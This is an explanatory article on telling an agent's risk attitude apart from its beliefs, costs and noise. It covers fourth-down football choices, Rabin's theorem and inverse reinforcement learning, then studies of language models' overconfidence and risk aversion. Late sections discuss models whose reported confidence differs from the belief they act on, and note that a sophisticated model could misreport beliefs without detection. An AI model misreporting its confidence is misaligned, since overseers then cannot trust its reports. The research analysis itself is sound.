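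Scientific American quotes Aaron Schatz, editor of the website Football Outsiders, who questioned the benchmark, arguing that defences would adapt if a team went for it more often. Coaches also know things the averages leave out, such as the strength of their own offence. Romer replies that if coaches went for it only when they had unusually good chances, those attempts should have done better than average, and they didn't.

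Later work found errors that bias the benchmark towards going for it. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies showing that benchmarks can be too aggressive because stronger teams are more likely to go for it. Match records also round distances, so two inches and 71 inches both count as one yard. Another study found that benchmark estimates are often less certain than reported. These errors matter most when the options are close in value. They are less likely to reverse the advice near the goal line, where Romer put the actual chance of a touchdown at about 45 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent needed to justify going for it.

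Unlike Romer, Sandholtz and colleagues assumed that coaches choose optimally but have unknown risk preferences. In their model, a coach maximises a chosen quantile of the value of the next situation instead of its average. A coach who maximises a low quantile judges each option by how well it does when things go badly. Most coaches' choices fitted low quantiles.

Sandholtz and colleagues also applied the method to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a statistical model that picks the option with the best estimated chance of winning. The bot appeared more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half of the field than in its own. It has the same objective everywhere, so this difference can't be a risk preference. They suggest that biased match data may be partly responsible. The same bias could affect the preferences they attribute to coaches, who showed the same difference between the two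 halves.

Romer proposed a test of his two explanations. If coaches were making mistakes, their behaviour should gradually change as data and analysis improved, but if they were following their preferences, their behaviour should stay the same. Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, found that choices from 2002 to 2013 still generally departed from the benchmark, and Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, knew of no evidence that coaches had changed in response to Romer's work. But Sandholtz and colleagues found that teams took more risks over the 2014 to 2022 seasons. This supports the mistake explanation, although going for it may also have become less dangerous to coaches' careers as it became more common.

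### Paying people in chances of a prize

Rewarding people's reports of their beliefs with lottery tickets for a single prize relies on the two-outcome principle. Experimenters have also used such tickets instead of money to try to make people's choices risk-neutral. Suppose each ticket gives a 1 per cent chance of $50, and someone can keep ten tickets or take a 60 per cent chance of getting twenty. Keeping the ten gives a 10 per cent chance of the prize and gambling gives 12 per cent, so every expected-utility maximiser who wants the prize should gamble.

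People don't reliably do this. Romer describes a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink in which subjects departed further from risk neutrality when paid in lottery tickets than when paid in money. Subjects were considerably risk-averse in the lotteries most like fourth-down decisions, which didn't involve a small chance of a very large gain or loss. They may have disliked uncertainty about their chances, or they may have applied habits learned from money to tickets.

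The result also weakens the case for using tickets to get honest reports of belief. Tickets can still help with diagnosis, because if someone understands the ticket gamble and refuses it, a concave utility function can't be the reason.

### Small errors in the assumed model

An observer who infers an agent's rewards using a slightly wrong model of how the agent chooses can be very wrong about what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order.

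They prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the error can reach 0.5, which they consider very large. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong. Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred rewards under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, including the usual models of noisy choice.

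Inferred rewards can include a bonus that the agent receives on entering a state and gives back on leaving it. The two cancel out only at the discount factor the observer assumed, which helps explain the result for discounting. Suppose the observer assumes 0.91 but the true factor is 0.90. A bonus of 1,000 then leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which could outweigh true rewards of about 1. The inferred rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly but would lead an agent with the true discount factor to behave differently.

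These are worst cases, and many wrong models will do less harm. Skalse and Abate note that the observer might avoid the problem by considering only a limited range of reward functions, provided the true one is among them. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that a mistake about which options the agent had can sometimes be catastrophic.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that an observer can misjudge the amount of choice noise in the usual models and still rank policies correctly, because the mistake only rescales the rewards. The same mistake can bias estimates of risk aversion, because changing the curvature of the usual one-parameter utility functions also changes the size of the differences in utility.

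## Changes to a task that separate the explanations

A mistaken model of an agent can fit one kind of choice perfectly, so an observer needs choices for which the rival models make different predictions. With the dollar gamble, the observer can design these choices by hand, changing one feature of the offer at a time and comparing the agent's response with each model's prediction.

### Five agents and seven changed offers

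Five agents decline the gamble at a 0.6 chance of success, and each differs from the benchmark in only one respect. The first is risk-averse, with α = 0.5. The second is pessimistic and believes the chance is 0.45. The third is noisy, with λ = 1, and declines 45 per cent of the time. The fourth is impatient, with δ = 0.8. The fifth pays a hidden fee of $0.30 on every contract it accepts.

The table shows what accepting is worth to each agent in dollars. An agent accepts if the number is positive. For the noisy agent, the table shows how often it declines.

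| Offer | Risk-averse | Pessimist | Impatient | Hidden fee | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 45% |
| Device with known 0.6 odds replaces the task | −0.05 | **+0.20** | −0.04 | −0.10 | 45% |
| Reverse bet | −0.42 | **+0.10** | −0.36 | −0.50 | 55% |
| Payment at once | −0.05 | −0.10 | **+0.20** | −0.10 | 45% |
| $1.20 for certain, paid later | **+0.20** | **+0.20** | −0.04 | −0.10 | 45% |
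| More time or computation | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 12% |
| One tenth of the stakes | **+0.02** | −0.01 | −0.004 | −0.28 | 50% |
| Ten times the stakes | −8.17 | −1.00 | −0.40 | **+1.70** | 12% |

The pessimist multiplies the prize by its believed chance of winning, then subtracts the price. This gives 0.45 × 2 − 1 = −0.10 for the original gamble and 0.55 × 2 − 1 = 0.10 for the reverse bet, which pays if the task fails. The impatient agent multiplies any later payment by 0.8, so it values the certain $1.20 at 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, the same as the gamble. The average gain is $0.20 at the original stakes and $2 at ten times the stakes, and the agent with the hidden fee subtracts $0.30 from each. The row for more time is based on the assumption that the extra time raises λ from 1 to 10.

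For the risk-averse agent, the amounts are certainty equivalents. With s dollars at stake instead of one, its decision threshold becomes

p* = exp(αs) / (1 + exp(αs))

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.51 at ten cents, 0.62 at a dollar and 0.99 at ten dollars, so when the probability of winning is 0.6, the risk-averse agent accepts only the ten-cent gamble. The noisy agent accepts less often as the stakes shrink, and its choices approach a coin flip, because the small difference in value between the options has little effect on what it chooses.

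No two columns match, and a few questions are enough to tell the agents apart. If an agent always refuses the gamble but takes the certain $1.20, it is either risk-averse or pessimistic, and using the device shows which. If it also refuses the certain $1.20, it is impatient or has a hidden fee, and offering payment at once shows which.

The observer has to repeat each question because the noisy agent can give any answer once by chance. It would refuse the gamble five times in a row about 2 per cent of the time. It would refuse the gamble five times in a row and then take the certain $1.20 five times in a row less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

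### Where the table fails

An agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains values the gamble at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −$0.20. Changing the stakes changes this value in proportion, so the agent refuses at every scale, as the pessimist does. The device separates these two, because the loss-averse agent refuses that gamble as well, while the pessimist accepts it. The loss-averse agent's answers differ from the risk-averse agent's only in the row with a tenth of the stakes.

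The observer can also remove the loss by offering a choice between a sure $1 and a 0.6 chance of $2. An agent that measures gains and losses against what it had before the offer now faces no loss, so it takes the gamble. The agent with α = 0.5 still prefers the sure dollar.

An agent also gives the same answer at every scale if only the odds and the ratio of the amounts matter to it. This is true of an agent with a utility of m^0.7 for a payment of m, and of one with the noisy perception that Khaw, Li and Woodford propose in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021). The response to scale in the risk-averse column therefore comes from exponential utility, and other forms of risk aversion do not always produce it.

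Several causes may also act together. Suppose an agent has α = 0.3, which gives a threshold of 0.57, and believes its chance is 0.55. It declines the original gamble. It accepts the device, as a pessimist would, because 0.6 is above 0.57. It also accepts a tenth of the stakes, as a risk-averse agent would, because that lowers its threshold to 0.51. An observer who tried only one of these changes would identify only one of the two causes.

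Conversely, a cause can be present even though removing it alone makes no difference, when the other cause is sufficient by itself. An agent with α = 0.5 and a believed chance of 0.45 refuses the device, since 0.6 is below 0.62, and refuses the smaller gamble, since 0.45 is below 0.51. If the observer makes both changes at once, the agent accepts. The observer should therefore try the changes together as well as one at a time.

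A single change may also alter two things at once. Replacing the task with a device removes the effort involved, so an agent that refused because of the effort will look pessimistic. Prompt payment removes both the delay and any doubt that the money will arrive. Extra time may also lead a pessimist to revise its estimate of the odds.

Higher stakes may make an agent concentrate harder, reach the limit of what it can afford, or become more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues discuss an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Holt and Laury argued that larger incentives increase people's risk aversion. If everyone faces the small stakes first, practice or fatigue could also change their choices, so the observer should vary the order.

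### Rabin's theorem as a test by scale

Utility over total wealth is nearly a straight line across a few cents or dollars unless it bends very sharply. Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows how sharply it must bend for someone to refuse a small favorable bet. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a shorter proof with tighter bounds.

Suppose an agent has a concave utility function u over its total wealth w, and at every level of wealth it refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. The refusal means that

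u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Now consider the $110 just below w. Because u is concave, the top $100 of that block adds at most 100/110 of the utility that the whole block adds:

u(w) − u(w − 100) ≤ (100/110) × [u(w) − u(w − 110)]

Together, these inequalities imply that each block of $110 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the block below it.

Call the utility of the next $110 one unit. The block after that adds at most 10/11 of a unit, the one after that at most (10/11)², and so on. However much the agent wins, the total can't exceed

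1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

Each successive $110 loss lowers utility by more than the one before. The first lowers it by at least 1.1 units, the second by at least 1.21, and k losses together by at least 11 × (1.1^k − 1). Eight losses lower it by at least 12.6 units. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $880, whatever it could win.

The result holds even if the agent would refuse the small bet only up to some level of wealth. Balter and colleagues also consider an agent with $290,000 that would refuse the small bet at any wealth up to $300,000. The table shows how large a gain this agent must then turn down.

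| Possible loss in an even bet | If it refuses to risk $100 for $101 | If it refuses to risk $100 for $105 | If it refuses to risk $100 for $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $415 | $483 | $601 |
| $1,000 | $1,107 | $1,918 | $2.4 million |
| $2,000 | $2,491 | $133,200 | $23.5 million |
| $10,000 | $38,730 | $23.2 million | $37.0 billion |

Under the theorem, a person with a single concave utility function over total wealth cannot both refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth and accept very favourable large bets. If an observer finds both kinds of choice, something other than the curvature of such a function must explain the small refusals. How much a small refusal implies about larger bets depends on how favourable the small bet is. Refusing to risk $100 to win $101 has quite moderate implications for bets of up to $2,000.

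The same test is much cheaper for the dollar gamble. An agent with α = 0.5 must refuse a 0.6 chance of any prize if the other 0.4 is a chance of losing more than $1.83, because no prize can add more than 1 to its utility. The observer can offer a 0.6 chance of winning $50 against a 0.4 chance of losing $2. If the agent accepts, exponential utility with α = 0.5 can't be the reason it refused the original gamble. The agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would easily accept this offer.

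Bundling many copies of a gamble is another way to change the scale. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses a bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a hundred independent copies of it. The agent with α = 0.5 values a hundred copies of the dollar gamble at about −$4.60 and declines them. A loss-averse agent that considers only the total accepts them, because the expected total gain is $20 and the chance of an overall loss is about 2 per cent.

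### Replies to the theorem

Rabin thought loss aversion explained the refusals of small bets. A loss-averse agent measures gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what it has now, which moves as the agent gets richer. It can therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, even if an extra dollar doesn't become less valuable to it as its wealth grows. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining anything above $2,000.

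Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested this explanation with 77 students in Rotterdam. Offered an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, 88 per cent refused. The students' utility for such amounts was nearly linear, and they weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. The researchers then adjusted each student's odds to cancel any difference in how that student weighted the probabilities of winning and losing. This barely changed the odds on average, and 87 per cent still refused.

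The most direct test presented the same final amounts in two ways. In one version, students received money first and then chose whether to take a bet that could win €11 or lose €10. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a bet that paid €21 or nothing, with a small initial payment to make the totals match. Students chose the safe option 78 per cent of the time in the first version and 62 per cent in the second. Theories based only on final wealth cannot explain this difference.

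Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox. The drop of 16 percentage points is evidence that it contributes, but most students still chose safely when neither option was described as a loss. Bleichrodt and colleagues had expected some caution to remain, because people tend to underweight the chance of the better of two gains. That explanation is plausible, but it means loss aversion alone doesn't explain caution in small bets generally.

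Some economists reply that expected utility still holds if the utility function applies to income from the bet instead of total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, examined this distinction by combining an experiment in Paraguay with survey data on people's income. Bleichrodt and colleagues say her later results favoured the view that people evaluate a bet separately from their wealth, and they regard utility of income as the same thing as reference dependence.

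A hidden cost can also produce the paradox. A comment on the LessWrong post *Rabin's paradox* points out that real bets have transaction costs and that a stranger offering a favourable bet may be running a scam. The $100/$110 bet gains $5 on average, so a fixed cost of $6 would make a risk-neutral agent refuse it at every level of wealth. At ten times the stakes, the average gain is $50 and the agent accepts. Fear of a scam lowers the agent's estimate of its chance of being paid, so the agent may still refuse at any scale.

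Others doubt that people refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses to risk $100 for $110 only if its wealth is $1,100 or less. In *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) similarly argue that refusing the bet over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion. They find that the paradox appears only at levels of risk aversion that the empirical evidence doesn't support.

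Experiments testing this premise have had conflicting results. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe a 2013 study by James Cox and colleagues that offered 41 German students bets to win €110 or lose €100 from starting amounts between €3,000 and €110,000. Most students refused at every starting amount tested, although each had only a small chance of playing for real money. In *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) concluded that the premise did not hold for a large sample of college students, and argued that the implausible predictions therefore don't apply to them.

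An observer can check the premise for a particular agent by giving it money and making the small offer again. If the agent starts to accept as it gets richer, the theorem does not apply, and ordinary curvature may explain its earlier refusals.

### Fitting the causes together

When several causes may be present, the observer needs one model that includes them all. For the dollar gamble and its variants, let s be the amount at stake, q the agent's believed chance of success and c its hidden cost. If the agent discounts the later payment before applying exponential utility, accepting is worth

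V = −(1/α) log[ q exp(−α(2δ − 1)s) + (1 − q) exp(αs) ] − c

and the agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λV)). For a trusted device, q equals the stated odds, and for payment at once, the observer replaces δ with 1. The observer then looks for the values of α, q, δ, c and λ that best explain all the choices together. Because V is an amount of money and declining is riskless, a higher α always makes acceptance less likely, which avoids the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester found when the logit rule uses expected utilities.

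Estimating the causes one at a time can give wrong answers even with perfect data. Suppose an agent has α = 0.3 and a hidden cost of $0.10, and the observer offers it only the device at a dollar, with immediate payment. The agent starts to accept when the probability of winning reaches 0.62, so an observer who assumes no hidden cost will estimate α at 0.5. At ten dollars, the agent's threshold is 0.95, while an agent with α = 0.5 and no hidden cost would need 0.99. The thresholds at one and ten dollars determine both α and the hidden cost. The observer can then return to the original task to estimate the agent's belief, and delay the payment to estimate its patience.

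Estimating an agent's discount factor together with its costs and risk attitude takes more data. Cheng and colleagues simulated an observer that had to identify all three from among 36 candidate combinations, and it learned more slowly than when the agent made single choices without discounting. As with single choices, it helps to ask next about the offer for which the leading explanations' predictions differ most.

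### Predicting choices left out of the fit

A model with five adjustable numbers will fit many patterns of choice, including some it does not explain. The observer can guard against this by fitting the model to some of the data and testing it on the rest.

Seror tested how few simple rules could describe people's lottery choices. He selected the best rules using half of the people, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. He measured how much the rules recovered of the part of the pattern that two trivial rules, always choosing left and always choosing right, would not produce. A single rule, based on the most striking difference between payoffs, recovered about 40 per cent of that part in the people left out. Adding a rule that compares the most likely payoffs raised this to 71 per cent, and four rules reached 90 per cent.

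Holding out some people's data tests whether a description applies to other people. To diagnose one agent, the observer should hold out tasks, preferably a whole kind of task. If two explanations predict the same choices for all dollar gambles, testing them on unseen dollar gambles can't separate them. The wrong model of the agent with α = 0.3 and a $0.10 cost would pass such a test. It would fail on a ten-dollar device with odds of 0.97, because it predicts that the agent will refuse and the agent accepts.

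The quality of the alternative models also matters, because almost any explanation can look necessary when it is compared only with poor ones. In one of Seror's data sets, 14 per cent of people followed simple rules more closely than a standard version of prospect theory could explain. The figure fell to 1.4 per cent when he used a model that let each person have a different reference point.

### Reporting a range

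The data often will not determine α exactly. Suppose an agent refuses the device at odds of 0.60 and accepts at 0.65, with a dollar at stake, prompt payment and no hidden cost. Its α then lies between ln(0.60/0.40) and ln(0.65/0.35), that is, between 0.41 and 0.62. Offers at odds between 0.60 and 0.65 would narrow the range.

If the observer can't exclude a hidden cost of up to $0.10, the lower end of the range falls to 0.20, because a less risk-averse agent with that cost would make the same two choices. If the cost could be slightly more than $0.20, the range extends to zero and the choices are no longer evidence of risk aversion. Repeating the same offers would reduce the uncertainty due to noise but wouldn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the observer has to measure the cost, for example by raising the stakes or offering a guaranteed gain small enough for the cost to matter.

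## Measuring a language model's risk attitude apart from its beliefs

An observer can ask a language model for its chance of success just before the model decides whether to take a gamble, and can easily repeat this hundreds of times. If the model acts on the chance it reports, the observer knows its belief and can work out its risk attitude from its choices. Barkan and colleagues took this approach with the programming contracts that pay or charge $1. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare six models with 100 people in three tasks.

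### Coding contracts with even odds

Barkan and colleagues took their contracts from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They found 271 tasks that all of their original models could solve and 193 that none could. A sequence of nine contracts can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the researchers built one sequence for each, so each contract had a 50 per cent chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, and so would a model that declined them all. A model that could predict its results perfectly would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

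For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined in a single reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code worked. It had access to all its earlier offers, decisions and results.

Every model was overconfident. Even at the ninth contract, each model's average reported chance of success was above 50 per cent. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell sharply, reaching about 50 per cent by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. GPT 4.1's reported confidence and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, because the models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

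### From thresholds to a utility function

To estimate risk attitudes, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by the model's wealth w, its total profit so far. In each group they found the reported chance p_T(w) that best separated acceptances from refusals. They then treated the model as indifferent at that threshold, as in the calculation for the refused gamble:

p_T u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) u(w − 1) = u(w)

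Rearranging this shows how much the next dollar is worth compared with the last one:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p_T)/p_T) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

Since the units of utility are arbitrary, they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and solved for the other values one at a time. If the threshold is 0.7 at every level of wealth, each dollar adds 3/7 as much utility as the one before, so u(2) is 1.43, u(3) is 1.61 and u(−1) is −2.33. This is exponential utility with α = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

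By this method, every model was risk-averse at every level of wealth. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant from −$2 upwards and lower below that, a pattern the researchers compare to a weak form of prospect theory. They also conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances they reported, because the thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions and the utility functions always increased with wealth.

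The second reason isn't evidence, because the method can't produce any other result. The ratio (1 − p_T)/p_T is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar always adds utility. The first reason is evidence, but a threshold can easily predict the decisions of a model that rarely declines. If a model accepts 95 per cent of offers, a threshold of zero predicts 95 per cent of its decisions even if its reports are unrelated to them. Some groups are also tiny, because only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable tasks, so a model can receive an offer while holding $8 at most twice.

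Wealth is also confounded with experience. A model that is $3 down has failed at least three times and can see those failures, so if its threshold differs, it may be responding to the failures rather than to the lost money. The equation also treats each contract as the last, but a model may accept early contracts partly to learn what it can do. That would lower its threshold and hide some of its risk aversion.

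### Overconfidence and caution that cancel out

Taken at face value, the results show models that are both overconfident and risk-averse. Overconfidence makes a model accept more often, while risk aversion makes it accept less often, so the two can cancel out. Suppose a model accepts when it reports a chance of success of at least 0.7, and its reports are 0.2 too high. It then accepts whenever its true chance is at least 0.5, which matches the benchmark policy. An observer who saw only its choices and the true odds would conclude that it was accurate and indifferent to risk.

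The errors cancel only at these stakes. With ten cents at stake, an agent with α = 0.85 has a threshold of 0.52, so this model would accept contracts with a true chance of success of 0.32 and lose money on average. With ten dollars at stake, it would refuse unless it was almost certain of success. Correcting only one error can also make the choices worse. If the model overstated its chances by only 0.1, it would turn down profitable contracts with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.6.

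When a model improves, it is also hard to tell whether its risk attitude or its confidence changed. An earlier abstract, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed the higher profits of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 to increased risk aversion, while the later paper emphasises reduced overconfidence. The later paper also treats Claude Sonnet 3.5's large fall in acceptances, after a fairly small fall in reported confidence, as a sign of high risk aversion. But the size of the fall in acceptances depends on how many confidence reports lie near the model's threshold for accepting. Suppose a risk-neutral model has a threshold of 0.50 and its reports are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.60. If every report falls by five percentage points, the model accepts half as often.

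Comparing thresholds at the same wealth would help. Every model has zero wealth at the first contract, and some return to zero later. If a model's threshold is higher when it returns, experience has changed how it turns its reports into decisions. If the threshold stays the same and the reports fall, the model has only become less confident.

### Obedience and inflated reports

The models may have been cautious because the researchers asked them to be. The prompt told models to maximise profit, which calls for a threshold of 0.5, but it also told them to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", and to be more judicious after failures. A model that takes "confident" to mean a 70 per cent chance will have a threshold of 0.7 even if it isn't risk-averse.

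The reports may also be higher than the model's *working belief*, the probability that governs its decision. Suppose a risk-neutral model is indifferent when its working belief is 0.5, but it reports 0.7. The observer then records a threshold of 0.7 and estimates α at 0.85, which reflects only the model's exaggerated report.

Inflated reports could therefore produce both main findings. Suppose a model bases its decisions on accurate beliefs but adds 0.2 whenever it is asked for its chance of success. It would look overconfident because its reports exceed its success rate, and risk-averse because it declines some contracts even when it reports a chance above 0.5. This would fit Claude Sonnet 3.5, which accepted about the right number of contracts but reported chances that were too high. It fits GPT 4.1 less well, because that model didn't become more selective after failing and made no money,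 which suggests that its decisions were overoptimistic too.

Changing the penalty for failure would help separate these explanations. The table shows the lowest reported chance of success at which a model would accept a contract that pays $1 if it succeeds.

| Model | Penalty of $0.25 | Penalty of $1 | Penalty of $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, reports its working belief | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
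| Risk-averse, α = 0.85, reports its working belief | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Declines below 0.7 because of the instruction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Risk-neutral, reports 0.2 above its working belief | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The last three rows are identical at a penalty of $1, the only penalty Barkan and colleagues used. The obedient model differs clearly from the other two at either of the other penalties. The risk-averse and exaggerating models are almost indistinguishable at $3 but differ at $0.25. Rerunning the experiment without the instruction to decline would be a simpler test of obedience, and gambles with stated odds would test for inflated reports.

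### Whether models act on the beliefs they report

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the chance a model reports may not be the "true confidence" that guides its decision. They reply that the reports strongly predict the decisions, and that the decisions are approximately rational if the reports are taken as beliefs. This is good evidence that the reports rise and fall with the beliefs that guide decisions, but not that the two are equal. If a model always reported a chance 0.2 higher than the one it acted on, its reports would still predict its decisions perfectly. The estimate of α depends on the level of the reports, so it requires the two to be equal.

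The format of the replies also makes a model's decision more likely to agree with its stated likelihood. Language models write one piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend on what came before. After writing a likelihood of 60 per cent, a model may choose the decision that seems to follow from that number, even if it would have decided differently had it not been asked for a likelihood.

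Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. In one, the models read a description of a patient and gave the probability of a condition. In the other, they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The main test doesn't require any assumption about the model's preferences. If the reported probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, the decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses the condition in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have it more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

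The test covered four medical data sets and four model settings: GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The reported probabilities failed the test in all 16 combinations, though for most models the failure was small. Adding a model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for the others. In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one.

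A model that exaggerated every belief by the same amount would pass both tests, since adding 0.2 to each belief loses no information and keeps them in the same order. The tests can therefore show that a report doesn't capture the whole belief the model acts on, but they can't show that the reported level is right. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving it, and that a sophisticated model could misreport without detection.

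The contract experiment already has the data for the first test, because the researchers know whether each task was solvable even when a model declined it. If a model reports a 0.7 chance of success for many contracts, and the ones it accepts are solvable more often than the ones it declines, its decisions depend on something besides the reported chance.

### Confidence measured inside the model

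An observer with access to a model's internal calculations doesn't have to rely on its text output. In multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer before producing one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities, adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy, to measure its confidence. They measured it before giving the model the option to abstain, then asked the same questions again with that option.

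GPT-4o answered 64 per cent of 1,000 factual questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained 57 per cent of the time, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77 per cent. The experiment stated no payoffs. If a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, and abstaining gained nothing, this threshold would imply an α of about 1.2. But a risk-neutral model would have the same threshold if it treated a wrong answer as 3.3 times as bad as a right answer was good. The prompt also urged caution, telling the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all did.

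The researchers also asked four models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence derived from probabilities, and each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of the belief behind its decisions. An observer who relies on it alone may attribute the effect of the rest of that belief to risk attitude.

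In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 67 per cent of questions when they subtracted the most and 7 per cent when they added the most. This is stronger evidence that confidence affects decisions than a correlation would be. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in abstaining, so the difference they added may have included a direct push towards answering. By their analysis, about two-thirds of the effect came through changes in confidence and a quarter through changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

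Stated confidence also depends on wording that has nothing to do with the task. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of putting short approving, critical or irrelevant remarks before questions. In three small models, such remarks raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. If a model's decisions stayed the same, adding an approving remark would therefore raise its estimated risk aversion.

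### The limit set by hidden reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. On a short coding task, such a model could write the whole solution before estimating its chance of success, so the estimate would no longer be a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned hidden reasoning off in the contract experiment. The estimates for these models, which include GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, describe them without a capability that people normally use. With reasoning on, a model might notice that the contract's break-even point is 0.5, and this could make it appear less risk-averse.

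Barkan and colleagues allowed hidden reasoning in a separate experiment with 499 longer software tasks, where the models could make up to 70 tool calls and reported their confidence after each one. The reasoning models were still overconfident, and were no better than the other models at predicting their success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also finds systematic overconfidence in multi-step tasks. But Barkan and colleagues gave the models no contracts to accept or decline in the longer tasks, so the results can't show whether reasoning changes the models' attitude to risk.

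### A curve from perceived danger to action

Sun and colleagues use a broader idea of belief. They ask each model or person to rate the danger of a situation from 0 to 100, rather than estimate a chance of success. They then compare the rating with what the model or person does, to distinguish an agent that misjudges danger from one that judges it accurately and accepts it.

| Task | Danger rating | Decision |
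|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | Share of vertical moves compared with forward moves while the wind is blowing |
| Assess a simulated patient from changing vital signs | Patient's risk at the time of the decision | Urgency on a five-level emergency scale |
| Invest in three assets after seeing their past prices | Market risk, given in the same reply as the decision | Division of money among the assets, especially the share in the most volatile one |

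The researchers sort the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and Y is the category, they fit the model

logit P(Y ≤ k | x) = θ_k − βx

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and the θ_k set the boundaries between categories. From this they calculate the average decision expected at each danger rating, which gives a curve. They summarise the curve with two numbers. The slope β is *risk sensitivity*, and a more negative value means that the agent becomes cautious more quickly as its danger rating rises. The area under the curve from x = 0 to x = 1 is *risk attitude bias*. It runs from 1 to 5, and a lower value means more caution across the whole range.

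Each model completed 100 trials of each task. The researchers also repeated identical conditions 30 times to measure consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, choosing the same category for similar danger ratings 99.7 per cent of the time on average. Grok 4 was the least consistent, at 80 per cent overall and 66 per cent in the triage task. Choice noise is therefore a small part of most models' behaviour in these tasks.

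No point on the measure corresponds to risk neutrality. The investment prompt gives no purpose for the portfolio, so there is no benchmark allocation. In the triage task, the researchers penalised underestimating urgency more than overestimating it, so a risk-neutral agent may do best by erring towards urgency. The triage decision is also close to a second danger rating, because the emergency scale measures how badly a patient needs help.

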